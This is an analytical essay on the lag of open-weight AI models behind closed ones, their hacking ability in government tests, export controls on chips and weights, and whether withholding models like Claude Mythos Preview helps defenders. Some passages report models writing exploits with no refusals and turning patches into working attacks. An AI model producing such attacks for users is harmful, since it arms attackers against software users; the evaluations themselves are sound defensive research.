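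The second test was a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been the best model at hacking even when it was new. AISI's upper figure of seven months therefore fits GLM-5.2 but understates DeepSeek's lag on long attacks. AISI treats the simulated attacks as weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has fewer of them.

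AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025, so the gap had narrowed. But two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, were unusually large advances in April 2026, and AISI warned that open models might not advance as much.

Kimi K3 came closer to the frontier but did not reach it. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it reached step 17 of the simulated attack on average. GLM-5.2 had reached step 11, and the best American models averaged 28.5. Kimi K3 also tried to turn 41 known flaws in browser software into working attacks. It never gained the ability to run arbitrary code, which the best closed models did with about 20 of the flaws.

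In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reported a lag of 6-7 months for Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3. Barry used an Epoch index instead of AISI's tests, so the two estimates don't show that the lag grew after July. It may have grown, though, because the lag on the skills that advanced in April keeps increasing until an open model matches those advances.

| Who measured it | When | Open model | Ability | Lag |
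|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | January 2023 to October 2025 | Best available each day | General | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | January to May 2026 | Best available each day | General | 4 months, or 6 under the stricter rule |
| CAISI | May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General | About 8 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | General | About 6 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | About 4 months |
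| AISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General | 93 days |

### Turning months into capability

A lag of four months means little without knowing how much the leaders improve in that time. One way to measure their improvement is by the length of task that a model can complete, where length is the time a skilled person would need. If that length doubles every d months, an open model with a lag of L months can complete tasks that are

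2^(−L/d)

times as long as the leaders' tasks. With a doubling time of four months, a four-month lag means half the length, and a seven-month lag means about 30%.

Progress may be slower than that in some fields. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* found that for models released since 2024, the length of hacking task they could complete doubled every 5.7 months. It also found that the open model GLM-5 was 5.7 months behind the leading models, so it could handle tasks about half as long.

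| Lag | Share of the leaders' task length, doubling every 4 months | Share, doubling every 5.7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 59% | 69% |
| 4 months | 50% | 61% |
| 7 months | 30% | 43% |
| 8 months | 25% | 38% |

If the best closed model could complete 16-hour tasks, and the length of task that models can complete doubled every four months, an open model seven months behind could complete tasks of just under five hours. Such a model might be adequate for an afternoon's work but useless for a two-day job.

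Users can also make up for a weaker model by trying again. Kimi K3 completed the whole simulated attack in one run out of ten, while the strongest closed models did so in six or seven. If Kimi K3's true success rate is 10% and each run is independent, ten attempts would give an attacker about a 65% chance of at least one success. The simulated network had no defenders, so this estimate assumes that nobody notices the failed attempts.

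Spending more on each attempt may help even more. In the hacking study, giving GPT-5.3 Codex a larger budget for the tasks it had failed raised the length of task it could complete from 3.1 hours to 10.5. At a doubling time of 5.7 months, that equals about ten months of progress. Open models may not benefit as much, but they are often cheap enough for users to try larger budgets. On tasks that both models solved reliably, AISI paid $12.50 a task for Opus 4.5 and $0.28 for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

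### Why the true lag may be different

Public benchmarks can make open models look closer to the frontier than they are. DeepSeek's own results for V4 Pro suggested a lag of about two months, while CAISI's suggested eight. DeepSeek chose which tests to report, whereas CAISI committed to its tests in advance and kept some private. On one private test of rewriting software in another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. Both scored 95% or more on three school mathematics competitions, so those tests could hardly separate them. Epoch suspects that open developers also work harder to raise their scores on public benchmarks.

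Other biases exaggerate the lag. AISI thinks it slightly underestimated open models because it did not tune its methods to get the most from them. CAISI and AISI also switched off some of the closed models' safeguards, which ordinary customers can't do. GLM-5.2 never refused to write an attack in CAISI's ten tests. For forbidden uses, the best open model may therefore be closer to the best closed model than the measured lag suggests, and could sometimes be more useful.

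A more serious problem is that every figure measures the lag from models outsiders could test. Closed developers don't always release their best models, and OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. If a company finishes a model three months before anyone outside can test it, and an open model matches it four months after that, the true lag is seven months rather than the measured four. Nobody outside the companies knows how much to add to the figures.

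### A few companies decide

The lag also depends on companies that could stop releasing weights. Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek made most of the open models in these comparisons. Alibaba published the weights of a large Qwen3 model in July 2025, but Epoch lists its Qwen3-Max, released that September, as available only through an API. Z.ai may face pressure to restrict its models in the same way. CAISI reports that it had revenue of $105 million in 2025 and a market value of about $65 billion by July 2026, more than 600 times that revenue. Investors who pay that price presumably expect its sales to grow a great deal.

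American releases are no more dependable. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* describes them as voluntary and one-off, and notes that the leading laboratories don't openly release even their older models. It proposes letting the laboratories cooperate on security without breaking competition law if they commit to regular open releases.

If Moonshot withdrew its models from new users and stopped publishing, Amazon's Ergo would still be available, and on Raschka's figures the lag would grow from three months to about six at most. If every open developer stopped publishing, the lag would grow by a month each month for as long as the frontier kept moving.

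### The hardware to run an open model

These lags also don't account for the hardware that a large open model needs. Just holding Kimi K3's 1.56 terabytes of weights would take 12 Nvidia H200s, common data-centre chips (or "accelerators") with 141 gigabytes of memory each. Moonshot reportedly recommends at least 64 accelerators. If each cost $3 an hour to rent, 64 would cost about $140,000 a month, which a company or a government could pay but very few individuals could.

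Most people would instead use hosting services, which can be very cheap. AISI estimated that one long simulated attack cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. But customers of these services would not have the independence that supporters of open weights want.

The lag is longer for people who want to run a model on their own computer. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an August 2025 finding that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the frontier within a year. A model that people can run privately may therefore reach a given level of ability several months after a larger open model does.

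Someone with a modest budget can already do serious damage with a model that is behind the frontier. In October 2026 Epoch reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes in six Firefox releases into working attacks before users received the updates, at a cost of roughly $1,000 per release.

### Would AI research widen the lag?

Leading companies can use their best models for their own research before anyone else has access to them. If this helped them improve faster than their followers, the lag would grow. Suppose the leaders' task length began to double every three months, while open developers continued to double theirs every four. An open model that started four months behind, with half the leaders' task length, would have a quarter of their task length after a year, and its lag would have grown to six months.

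The gap in task length could also grow while the lag in months stays the same. If both groups sped up to doubling their task lengths every two months, an open model that stayed four months behind would fall from half the leaders' task length to a quarter.

Open developers can use AI for research too, including closed models that anyone can pay for. The leaders' advantage would depend on how much better their unreleased models are and how many copies they can afford to run. They would still need to test new ideas with large training runs, which take time and chips however good their AI is at research.

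The published figures don't show the gap steadily widening. Epoch's estimate rose by a month between its two periods, while AISI's fell, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was only about three months behind in December. But these figures leave out unreleased models, so they wouldn't show whether the companies' internal models are pulling further ahead.

An outside evaluator could check for a growing lag by testing each company's best internal model on the day its staff began to use it, giving the same private tests to open models, and recording the gap in both months and task length. To find out whether AI-assisted research was the cause, a company could randomly assign similar research projects to teams using its internal model, the best public closed model or the best open one. If the teams with the internal model got the same results much sooner, and the lag behind internal models grew from one quarter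 to the next, there would be good reason to think AI-assisted research was widening it. If all three groups took about the same time, a growing lag would need another explanation, such as the leaders' larger budgets.

### Does access become public?

Open developers have so far matched the general ability of closed models in well under two years, and recently in less than one. This is good evidence that outsiders can eventually use most levels of ability that a closed company reaches first. It is weaker evidence that they can use the best AI at any given time, because closed models have stayed ahead throughout, and by more than the lag in months suggests.

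The record is also too short to be much of a guide to AGI. It covers less than four years, during which publishing weights was legal and often good for business. A company that built AGI might earn far more by keeping the weights private, and its government might not let it publish them. If releases continue as they have, people outside the first company could have access to AGI within a year of its public launch, although many would need a hosting service to run it. But we can't infer from past lags whether any company would still be willing and allowed to publish the weights.

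## Whether governments can stop the spread

Governments can ban companies from publishing model weights, and they can restrict exports of the chips that developers need. People who call the spread of AGI inevitable expect such controls to fail, but they may mean that nobody can prevent the spread, that nobody can even delay it, or that governments could prevent it but none will make the sacrifices required. A control that worked for ten years and then failed would show that governments can delay the spread, but not that they can prevent it.

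Imperfect controls can also make a large difference. For example, cutting outsiders' yearly chance of reproducing a secret system from 10% to 2% would raise the chance that none of them reproduces it within 20 years from about 12% to about 67%.

### Nuclear weapons

The United States tried secrecy first. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made almost all information about building nuclear weapons secret by default, and the US stopped sharing its work even with Britain, which had helped develop the first bombs. In July 1949, the CIA thought the Soviet Union would most likely have its first bomb in mid-1953, but the Soviets tested one the next month. They had capable physicists, and spies such as Klaus Fuchs, who had worked at Los Alamos, had given them details of the American design.

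American officials had also considered international ownership. The Acheson–Lilienthal report of March 1946 assumed that the secret of the atomic bomb would not last. It proposed an international authority that would own the world's uranium and run every plant that could make material for bombs, while countries did less dangerous nuclear work under licence. The report expressed doubt that inspectors could police the dangerous plants if rival governments owned them.

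Bernard Baruch presented a revised version to the United Nations that June. Under his plan, no country could veto the punishment of violators, and the US would keep its bombs until the system was working. The Soviet Union wanted the US to give up its bombs first, and the plan never took effect.

Knowledge of how to design nuclear weapons continued to spread. In 1964 Livermore, an American weapons laboratory, asked young physicists with no access to nuclear secrets to design a bomb from public sources. They had a credible design within three years. But a bomb also needs several kilograms of plutonium, or a larger amount of highly enriched uranium, and making either requires expensive plants that are hard to hide.

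The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which came into force in 1970, relies heavily on controlling this material. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to build them and to accept inspections. In return, they got help with peaceful nuclear technology and a promise that the nuclear powers would pursue disarmament. President Kennedy had warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb by the 1970s. Today nine do: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea.

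Scarce material only partly explains why so few countries have nuclear weapons. Germany and Japan could almost certainly build them, and South Africa built six and then dismantled them. Many governments decided that an ally's protection was enough or that a bomb wasn't worth the sanctions. The nuclear case therefore shows that knowledge can spread much further than weapons, but this depended on most countries being willing to go without them.

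### Encryption

In the 1990s the US classified strong encryption as a munition and restricted its export. Exported software could generally use secret keys of only 40 bits, which have about a trillion possible values. In 1995 a French student broke a 40-bit key in about eight days.

The programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a strong encryption program, in 1991, and copies soon reached other countries. Supporters later printed its source code in books, which were legal to export, and volunteers in Europe scanned the pages back into computers. By 2000, the US government had dismantled most of its restrictions on exporting encryption. *Sovereign by necessity?* attributes this to academic publication, open-source software and pressure from industry.

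PGP ran on an ordinary computer, so the government had no equivalent of uranium to withhold. Export controls failed to prevent the spread of strong encryption but did delay its use. Many programs used weak keys for years, and in 2015 researchers found that attackers could still trick many websites into using the old export-grade encryption.

| | Can people copy it cheaply? | What else do they need to use it? |
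|---|---|---|
| Bomb-grade uranium | No | A bomb design and skilled engineers |
| Encryption software | Yes | An ordinary computer |
| AI chips | No | Electricity, and either weights or a way to train them |
| Model weights | Yes | Anything from one graphics card to dozens of data-centre chips |
| AI algorithms | Yes | Skilled staff, data, and many chips to train a frontier model |

### Chips

Chips are the part of AI most like uranium, because only a few companies can make the most advanced ones. Hindustan Times' *China’s AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips* puts China at least ten years behind the US in making such chips. The US has restricted exports of advanced chips to China since October 2022.

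But a developer can use a chip without importing it. Chinese laboratories trained models on Nvidia chips in countries such as Malaysia and Indonesia, and some data centres in China used smuggled ones. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a rule, which took effect on 19 November 2026, meant to stop companies from avoiding the export restrictions by using data centres in third countries (BIS 2026).

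Exporters now need a licence to supply a data centre abroad that will give companies based in China or other countries under US arms embargoes more computing power than about 750 Nvidia H100s. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the rule also requires licences for sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the government sees a high risk that buyers will pass chips on. American companies can qualify for exceptions.

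The limit is low enough to obstruct the training of a flagship model. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) cites an estimate that the largest Chinese training runs have used about 2 × 10^25 operations. At 40% of their maximum speed, 750 H100s would take about two years to perform that many operations.

Chinese AI developers already show signs of delay. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* reports that Z.ai missed its November target for GLM-5.5, partly because American companies had become better at blocking distillation. The new chip rule could push the release into 2027. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing. These claims come from unnamed sources, and Z.ai did release a smaller model, GLM-5.4, in late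 November.

Longer gaps between releases would leave the public with older models. If an open model came out every six months, each three months behind the frontier at release, the best one available would be six months behind on average. With a year between releases and the same lag at release, the average would be nine months.

Chinese developers are looking for ways around the rule. Moonshot is trying to rent more computing power in Europe and plans to approach Chinese chipmakers. DeepSeek has reportedly been training its next flagship model on Huawei chips. Paul Triolo, a consultant quoted in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), calls 2027 "a critical year" for learning whether Chinese hardware can sustain long training runs. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the gap with American models to widen at first, but thinks switching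 to Chinese chips could eventually make Chinese developers less vulnerable to foreign restrictions.

Satellite navigation is a discouraging precedent for the US. The US kept the ability to deny other countries its GPS signal in a crisis. *Sovereign by necessity?* argues that this possibility alone led Europe, Russia and China to spend tens of billions of dollars on their own systems.

Chips also differ from uranium in that AI developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with fewer of them. The computing needed to train a model of a given ability has fallen by about two-thirds a year. At that rate, a model that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 400 in five years, well below the 750-chip limit. Chip controls can delay the spread of a given ability, but to prevent it, governments would have to keep lowering the limit or slow the improvement in algorithms.

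### Model weights

A government can control a model's weights fairly easily while they remain on a company's servers. In January 2025 the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule placed the weights of the most advanced closed models under export control. The Trump administration abandoned the rule that May, before its main requirements took effect, but kept the legal powers behind it.

On 12 June 2026, the US government used export controls to require Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models. According to *Sovereign by necessity?*, this was the first time the US had enforced them against access to a running model rather than chips or weights. The order worked almost immediately. But Anthropic could not separate users by nationality, so Americans lost access too, and the French president warned that European governments could not build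 on models that might disappear overnight. Foreign customers regained access to Fable on 1 July, with tighter safeguards.

Published weights are more like encryption software. The US cannot make people abroad delete their copies of Kimi K3, but it could restrict how Americans use Chinese models. Reports that it was considering such restrictions led to two industry letters in July 2026.

The Little Tech Association, which represents start-ups, told the government in a letter on 22 July that losing access to foreign models would weaken American start-ups and leave a few large companies with a monopoly, according to The Indian Express' *Why Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta want the US to support open-weight AI*. The association accepted stricter security requirements for sensitive government systems that use models controlled or operated from a rival country. It did not think those requirements should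 apply to an American company running a downloaded copy on its own servers, unless the foreign developer kept some control or access to data.

Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and others published a joint letter two days later. Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026) reports that the signatories acknowledged "real and distinct risks", including that modified copies are hard to trace or reverse. But they argued that defenders need models as capable as those attackers use, and that relying on a few closed models would create single points of failure. They also asked the government not to treat all distillation as theft. Microsoft said that more than 270 organisations had signed by 3 August.

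Many signatories sell chips or cloud services that people use to run open models, so they had a commercial interest in the outcome. OpenAI also signed, although The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions* cites a New York Times report that the company was privately lobbying for restrictions on Chinese open models. According to the same report, the White House preferred bans on particular models to a general ban.

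The government has since moved in that direction. Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor* describes an order, made public in October, that banned DeepSeek from federal civilian systems. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) found in mid-October that the US had not blacklisted any Chinese developer over distillation. On 20 November two House committees recommended banning all Chinese models from federal systems and removing them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. Private companies could still use the models elsewhere, so the letters' signatories had largely got what they wanted by then. It is unclear how much the letters influenced the government.

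A general ban would also be hard to enforce. The report from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the select committee on China compares Chinese models with Huawei equipment, which Congress funded a $5 billion programme to remove from American networks. But a model is harder for inspectors to find than a radio on a mobile-phone mast, because a company can download it, modify it, rename it and build it into another product. Cursor, for example, built its coding model Composer 2 on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5.

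The largest models would be easier to restrict. The Little Tech Association pointed out in its letter that the cloud companies that host them can check users and record what they do. A company running a small model on its own computer would be much harder to catch.

China may do more than the US to reduce the supply of open weights. On 16 October it published draft rules that would require a licence to export the weights and core know-how of any model that has at least two trillion parameters, took at least 10^26 operations to train, or ranks among the world's top ten. ChinaTalk notes that the draft exempts technology that is already public, so Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, would not need a licence. GLM-5.5, which Z.ai designed with about three trillion, probably would.

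China's draft AI export controls would still let foreigners use Chinese models through websites and APIs, according to *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026). If China adopted them and granted few licences, people abroad would no longer get their own copies of the best Chinese models. The controls would be fairly easy to enforce, because a well-known company can't publish weights in secret, but they would do nothing about theft or developers in other countries.

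### Algorithms

Algorithms are the hardest part of AI to control, because an engineer can carry a useful idea in their head. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 possible ways for governments to check that nobody is doing banned research. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants an international halt to superintelligence development, is uncertain whether they would be enough.

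Known laboratories would be the easiest to check. Inspectors could work there full-time, as they do at American nuclear power plants, and use AI to search the laboratories' code for banned experiments. They could also examine training runs on large, declared clusters of chips for unfamiliar methods. Someone might discover a better algorithm in secret, but they would probably need one of those clusters to make full use of it.

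Scher's most difficult problem is finding small secret data centres. He cites a study which found that about half of the new methods used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 were developed with less computing power than eight H100s provide. Scher knows of no way to find every cluster of that size. The value of some important methods only becomes clear in larger experiments, which would be easier to detect, but a secret project could still make progress.

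Governments could also monitor the people who can advance the frontier of AI. Scher thinks there are tens of thousands of them at most today, few enough for intelligence agencies to monitor many of them. Rewards could encourage whistleblowers to report secret projects. The US Securities and Exchange Commission has paid whistleblowers over $2 billion since 2010. International inspections might be less dependable. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention can demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member country, but none has ever done so.

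Watching people would help much less if AI systems could do the research themselves. A secret project would then need only chips and a capable model. Inspectors could try to keep such models off the chips they monitored, but no test can currently establish the full extent of what a model can do.

Restrictions might slow progress even if some researchers broke them. Scher guesses that a credible ban would reduce the effort put into frontier research to between 1% and 10% of its previous level. If a 90% cut in effort slowed progress by the same proportion, the computing needed for a given ability would fall by about 10% a year instead of by two-thirds. A model that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 58,000 after five years instead of 400, so chip controls would remain useful for much longer. But progress might slow less if the most talented researchers continued in secret or used AI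 to replace lost staff.

### The price of prevention

Governments can delay the spread of AGI. Secrecy didn't stop the Soviet bomb, but controls on nuclear material have helped keep most countries from getting nuclear weapons, and controls on encryption kept weak keys in use for years. Chinese developers now seem to expect American restrictions to delay them by several months. These examples don't show that governments could stop the spread permanently. To have a reasonable chance of doing so, they would probably need to track most of the world's advanced chips, restrict research in every country that could do it, and stop companies from publishing weights.

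So far the US has been willing to make sacrifices for some delay in the spread of AGI. Stan (2026), in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*, reports that a government panel approved trade restrictions on the firms, but that the Trump administration held back in June to avoid friction with Beijing. Five months later it imposed the chip rule despite the likely cost to Nvidia. The Business Times cites a report that Nvidia then told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers to four South-east Asian countries. The administration's willingness to make sacrifices can evidently change within months, so it is too early to conclude that no government will ever make the sacrifices needed for prevention.

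Preventing the spread of AGI would cost far more than lost chip sales, because governments would have to give up much of the income that AGI might bring. Scher also warns that they could misuse the monitoring of researchers for political repression. The US could not restrict research in China without China's agreement.

Countries without AGI would want something in return for agreeing not to build it, as countries without nuclear weapons did under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Governments that have AGI could promise them reliable access to it as a service. Countries that lost access to Anthropic's models in June 2026 would have good reason to doubt that promise.

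## Whether delaying access reduces harm

Even a government that can't prevent the spread of a dangerous AI ability may be able to delay it by months or years. Delay also makes honest users wait, so it is worthwhile only if it holds back people who would do harm and if everyone else uses the time to prepare.

### Adaptation buffers

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the period between when people can clearly foresee a dangerous ability and when that ability is widely available. Toner was responding to Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who had proposed keeping such abilities from terrorists indefinitely by tracking advanced chips, guarding model weights and building safeguards into models.

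Toner accepts that chip controls can limit who builds the most advanced AI systems, because those systems need ever larger computing clusters. But a terrorist needs only a model good enough to help attack, say, a power grid, and the cost of building one falls every year. She compares this to a world in which making a nuclear bomb took less and less uranium. Inspectors could start by watching enrichment plants, but they would end up watching anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

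Toner would prefer a limited delay, with a large effort to strengthen defences during it. Governments could train the operators of critical infrastructure to expect AI-assisted attacks, and software companies could build the best models into their defences before attackers have equivalents. Governments could also prepare for biological attacks by checking orders of synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment and funding vaccines that work against many strains. Toner offers these ideas as a sketch and says she is not an expert in cybersecurity or biosecurity.

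The buffer can also start earlier. If tests show a year in advance that models will help novices make a known pathogen, defenders gain a year to prepare without anyone withholding a model. Toner thought this buffer had already begun when she wrote, because OpenAI had reported that its models were close to giving novices meaningful help.

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), by Bernardi and colleagues, sorts preparations by when they take effect. Avoidance makes dangerous uses less likely even though people are capable of them, defence blocks or weakens an attack, and remedies limit the damage afterwards. For a hospital that fears AI-written ransomware, the threat of prosecution would be avoidance, up-to-date software would be defence, and offline copies of patient records would be a remedy. Bernardi and colleagues expect some preparation to happen by itself, but think that enough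 preparation will take foresight and considerable investment.

Toner admits that a buffer may be too short. Someone might discover a technique that suddenly makes models the public already has much better at hacking, leaving almost no time to prepare. She also limits her argument to misuse. People have long dealt with the misuse of dangerous tools, but they have no experience with machines more capable than themselves.

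### Do attackers or defenders gain more?

Withholding knowledge can increase harm if defenders would have made better use of it than attackers. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) examines which side gains more when researchers publish their work on AI. The answer depends partly on whether attackers would discover the same thing independently and whether an adequate defence exists.

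In computer security, people who find a flaw in software usually tell its maker privately and publish the details later, commonly after 90 days. Publication often helps defenders more than attackers, because the maker can fix the flaw and users can install the fix. Shevlane and Dafoe warn AI researchers not to assume the same is true of AI. Suppose a paper explains how to imitate anyone's voice from a few seconds of audio. Banks can stop accepting voices as passwords, but a software update can't stop people from believing a caller who sounds like their daughter.

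### A simple calculation

A made-up example shows how the length of a delay interacts with attackers' other options. Suppose a developer withholds a model that is good at finding software flaws. The gain from withholding it is

gain = (1 − p) × h × min(L, T) − b × L

where p is the share of attackers who get the same ability elsewhere, h is the monthly harm all the attackers would do with it, b is the monthly benefit that honest users forgo, L is the number of months the developer withholds the model, and T is the number of months defenders need to prepare. The smaller of L and T matters because withholding the model prevents no further harm once defenders are ready.

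Let h be $10 million, b $4 million, L four months and T three months. If no attacker has another source (p = 0), the delay prevents $30 million of harm and costs honest users $16 million, for a net gain of $14 million. If 60% of attackers have another source, the delay prevents only $12 million of harm, for a net loss of $4 million. The delay breaks even when about 47% of attackers have another source.

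The developer also waited a month too long. Releasing the model after three months would have raised the gain from $14 million to $18 million with p = 0. With p = 0.6, the developer would have broken even instead of losing $4 million.

This calculation assumes that defenders prepare equally fast with or without the model. If they can't start until they have it, the delay only postpones the harm. With p = 0, attackers would still do $30 million of harm after the release, and honest users would have lost $16 million without any reduction in harm. With p = 0.6, attackers with another source would also do $24 million of harm during the wait, bringing the total loss from the delay to $40 million. A developer can reduce this problem by giving defenders the model first.

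### A model of who has to wait

Daniel Commey's *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) presents an economic model of open-weight release, in which a laboratory has finished an AI model useful for both attack and defence. It divides the people affected into three groups. Sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies and organised criminals, can steal weights, distil a hosted model or use a foreign one. Opportunistic adversaries attack only if it is easy. Defenders are spread across many organisations, and often have less money and fewer alternatives than the sophisticated adversaries.

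Commey measures the welfare from a release policy r as

W(r) = ∫ e^(−ρt) [b_r(t) − H_r(t)] dt − I_r

with the integral running from the release decision into the indefinite future. Here b_r(t) is the benefit at time t, H_r(t) is the harm, and ρ is a discount rate that gives later years less weight. I_r is a one-time cost for losses that nobody can undo, which is higher for open weights. The harm includes opportunistic misuse, plus damage that grows disproportionately as sophisticated adversaries get further ahead of defenders.

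He assumes that each group's chance of finding a substitute for the withheld model stays constant over time. In his baseline case, sophisticated adversaries take 1.05 years on average to find one and defenders take 1.43. After one year, about 39% of these adversaries and 50% of the defenders would still have no substitute, so an immediate release would give the ability to a larger share of defenders than of sophisticated adversaries. But it would also give it to nearly all the opportunistic attackers, who have few other ways to get it. The fact that sophisticated adversaries find substitutes faster than defenders is therefore not enough to justify open release.

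| Policy | Who gets the model | Welfare in the baseline case | Share of 2,048 cases in which it does best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled access | Approved users of a hosted service | −1.459 | 18.3% |
| Defender-first window | Selected defenders, then everyone | −1.067 | 31.3% |
| Open weights with safeguards | Everyone at once | −1.112 | 43.6% |
| Open weights with minimal restrictions | Everyone at once | −1.955 | 6.8% |

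In Commey's model, the best defender-first window lasts 1.72 years and only narrowly beats open weights with safeguards. He warns against treating that length as a recommendation because it is close to the two-year maximum he imposed. Safeguards help in the model because they deter some opportunistic attackers, even though sophisticated users can remove them.

A window gives defenders a real head start only if they put their protection in place before adversaries find a substitute and before the public release. The probability of this is

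P = μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

where μ is the rate at which defenders deploy protection, λ is the rate at which sophisticated adversaries find substitutes, and τ is the length of the window in years. With the baseline rates of 2.5 and 0.95, a four-month window succeeds about half the time and a 1.72-year window about 72% of the time. If defenders needed two years on average and adversaries only three months, even a permanent window would succeed just 11% of the time.

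All the inputs are illustrative, and the percentages in the table depend heavily on the ranges Commey chose, so they are not probabilities that a policy is right. Controlled access did best in 7.7% of cases when he narrowed the ranges and 32.3% when he widened them. It also did much better when opportunistic misuse was severe, so someone who expects many amateur attackers could accept the model and still oppose open release.

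The model is least realistic about open-weight releases by competitors. Commey assumes that adversaries and defenders find substitutes independently, but a competitor's open release reaches both groups on the same day. Open-weight models have recently come out four to seven months after the closed models they match in hacking ability. Withholding a model may therefore delay both groups only until a matching open model is released, except for adversaries who can steal or distil the withheld model sooner.

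### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic gave selected defenders a head start through access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not plan to make generally available. *Project Glasswing* (2026), its announcement, said the model could help people find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled humans. Anthropic named eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and gave access to over 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It hoped to offer similar models more widely once it had better safeguards, but set no date.

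In a May update, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic reported that the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* gives a total of at least 129,000 verified flaws found between April and July. That figure comes from a survey of some of the partners and doesn't show how many of the flaws were fixed.

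Fixing flaws has been much slower, at least in open-source software, where public counts exist. By 2 November, according to Anthropic (2026), its models had found 37,966 possible flaws in open-source software. The company had reported 5,087 to the software's maintainers and knew of 629 that they had patched, about 12% of those reported. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck counted only 217 entries marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger. Garrity had counted 202 in September, in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026). Anthropic added more than half of the ledger's entries after the September count, so maintainers may not have had time to deal with many of them.

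Maintainers, who are often volunteers, have to check each report, write a fix and test it. Anthropic says that a serious flaw takes two weeks to patch on average, and that some maintainers asked it to send reports more slowly. False alarms add to the work. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program cURL, received 45 reports and had analysed 34 of them by early November. Poireault reports that 19 were not vulnerabilities and that Stenberg had confirmed six as low severity.

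Companies that fix their own code have worked faster. In three weeks, customers of Anthropic's Claude Security product used Claude Opus 4.7, a publicly available model, to patch over 2,100 flaws. This suggests that many defenders need people to check and fix code more than they need exclusive access to the best model.

A patch also protects nobody until users install it. Claude helped Anthropic find a flaw in Linux that could let an attacker take over some servers without logging in. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) reports that the main Linux developers fixed it in mid-October, but that two popular versions, Ubuntu and Red Hat, were still vulnerable on 31 October. A security researcher had found about 2.1 million servers reachable through the affected feature. Publishing the fix had shown attackers where to look, and unknown people were already scanning the internet, apparently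 for the flaw.

### How long the head start lasted

In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted that many other AI companies would have models similar to Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months. Anthropic's lead over OpenAI was probably shorter. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which came out the same month as Mythos Preview, was also a large advance in hacking, and GPT-6 Astra followed in September. By mid-October, according to Hackaday, OpenAI had an unreleased model that produced 948 working attacks on a standard desktop version of Linux for about $1.2 million. Each attack could give an ordinary user account full control of the computer.

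OpenAI also restricted its models' strongest hacking abilities, so its progress did not immediately help criminals. Open-weight models were a bigger threat to defenders' head start, but they took longer to catch up. Kimi K3, released in July, did much worse than the best American models in simulated attacks. Defenders therefore had at least three months, and probably more, before any open-weight model matched Mythos Preview. Much open-source software was still unpatched after nearly seven months, so for that software T in the simple formula was probably longer than L.

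In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier denies that Mythos Preview was better than other models at finding flaws, and complains that Anthropic refuses to release details. Restricted access made such claims harder to settle because outsiders could not run independent benchmarks, as ITPro pointed out at the launch. The UK's AI Security Institute did test the model, and found that it was the first to complete both of the institute's simulated network attacks. Schneier could still be right, since the model's main advantage may have been in turning flaws into attacks rather than finding them. If so, there was good reason to keep it from criminals, but defenders could have found many of the same flaws with public models.

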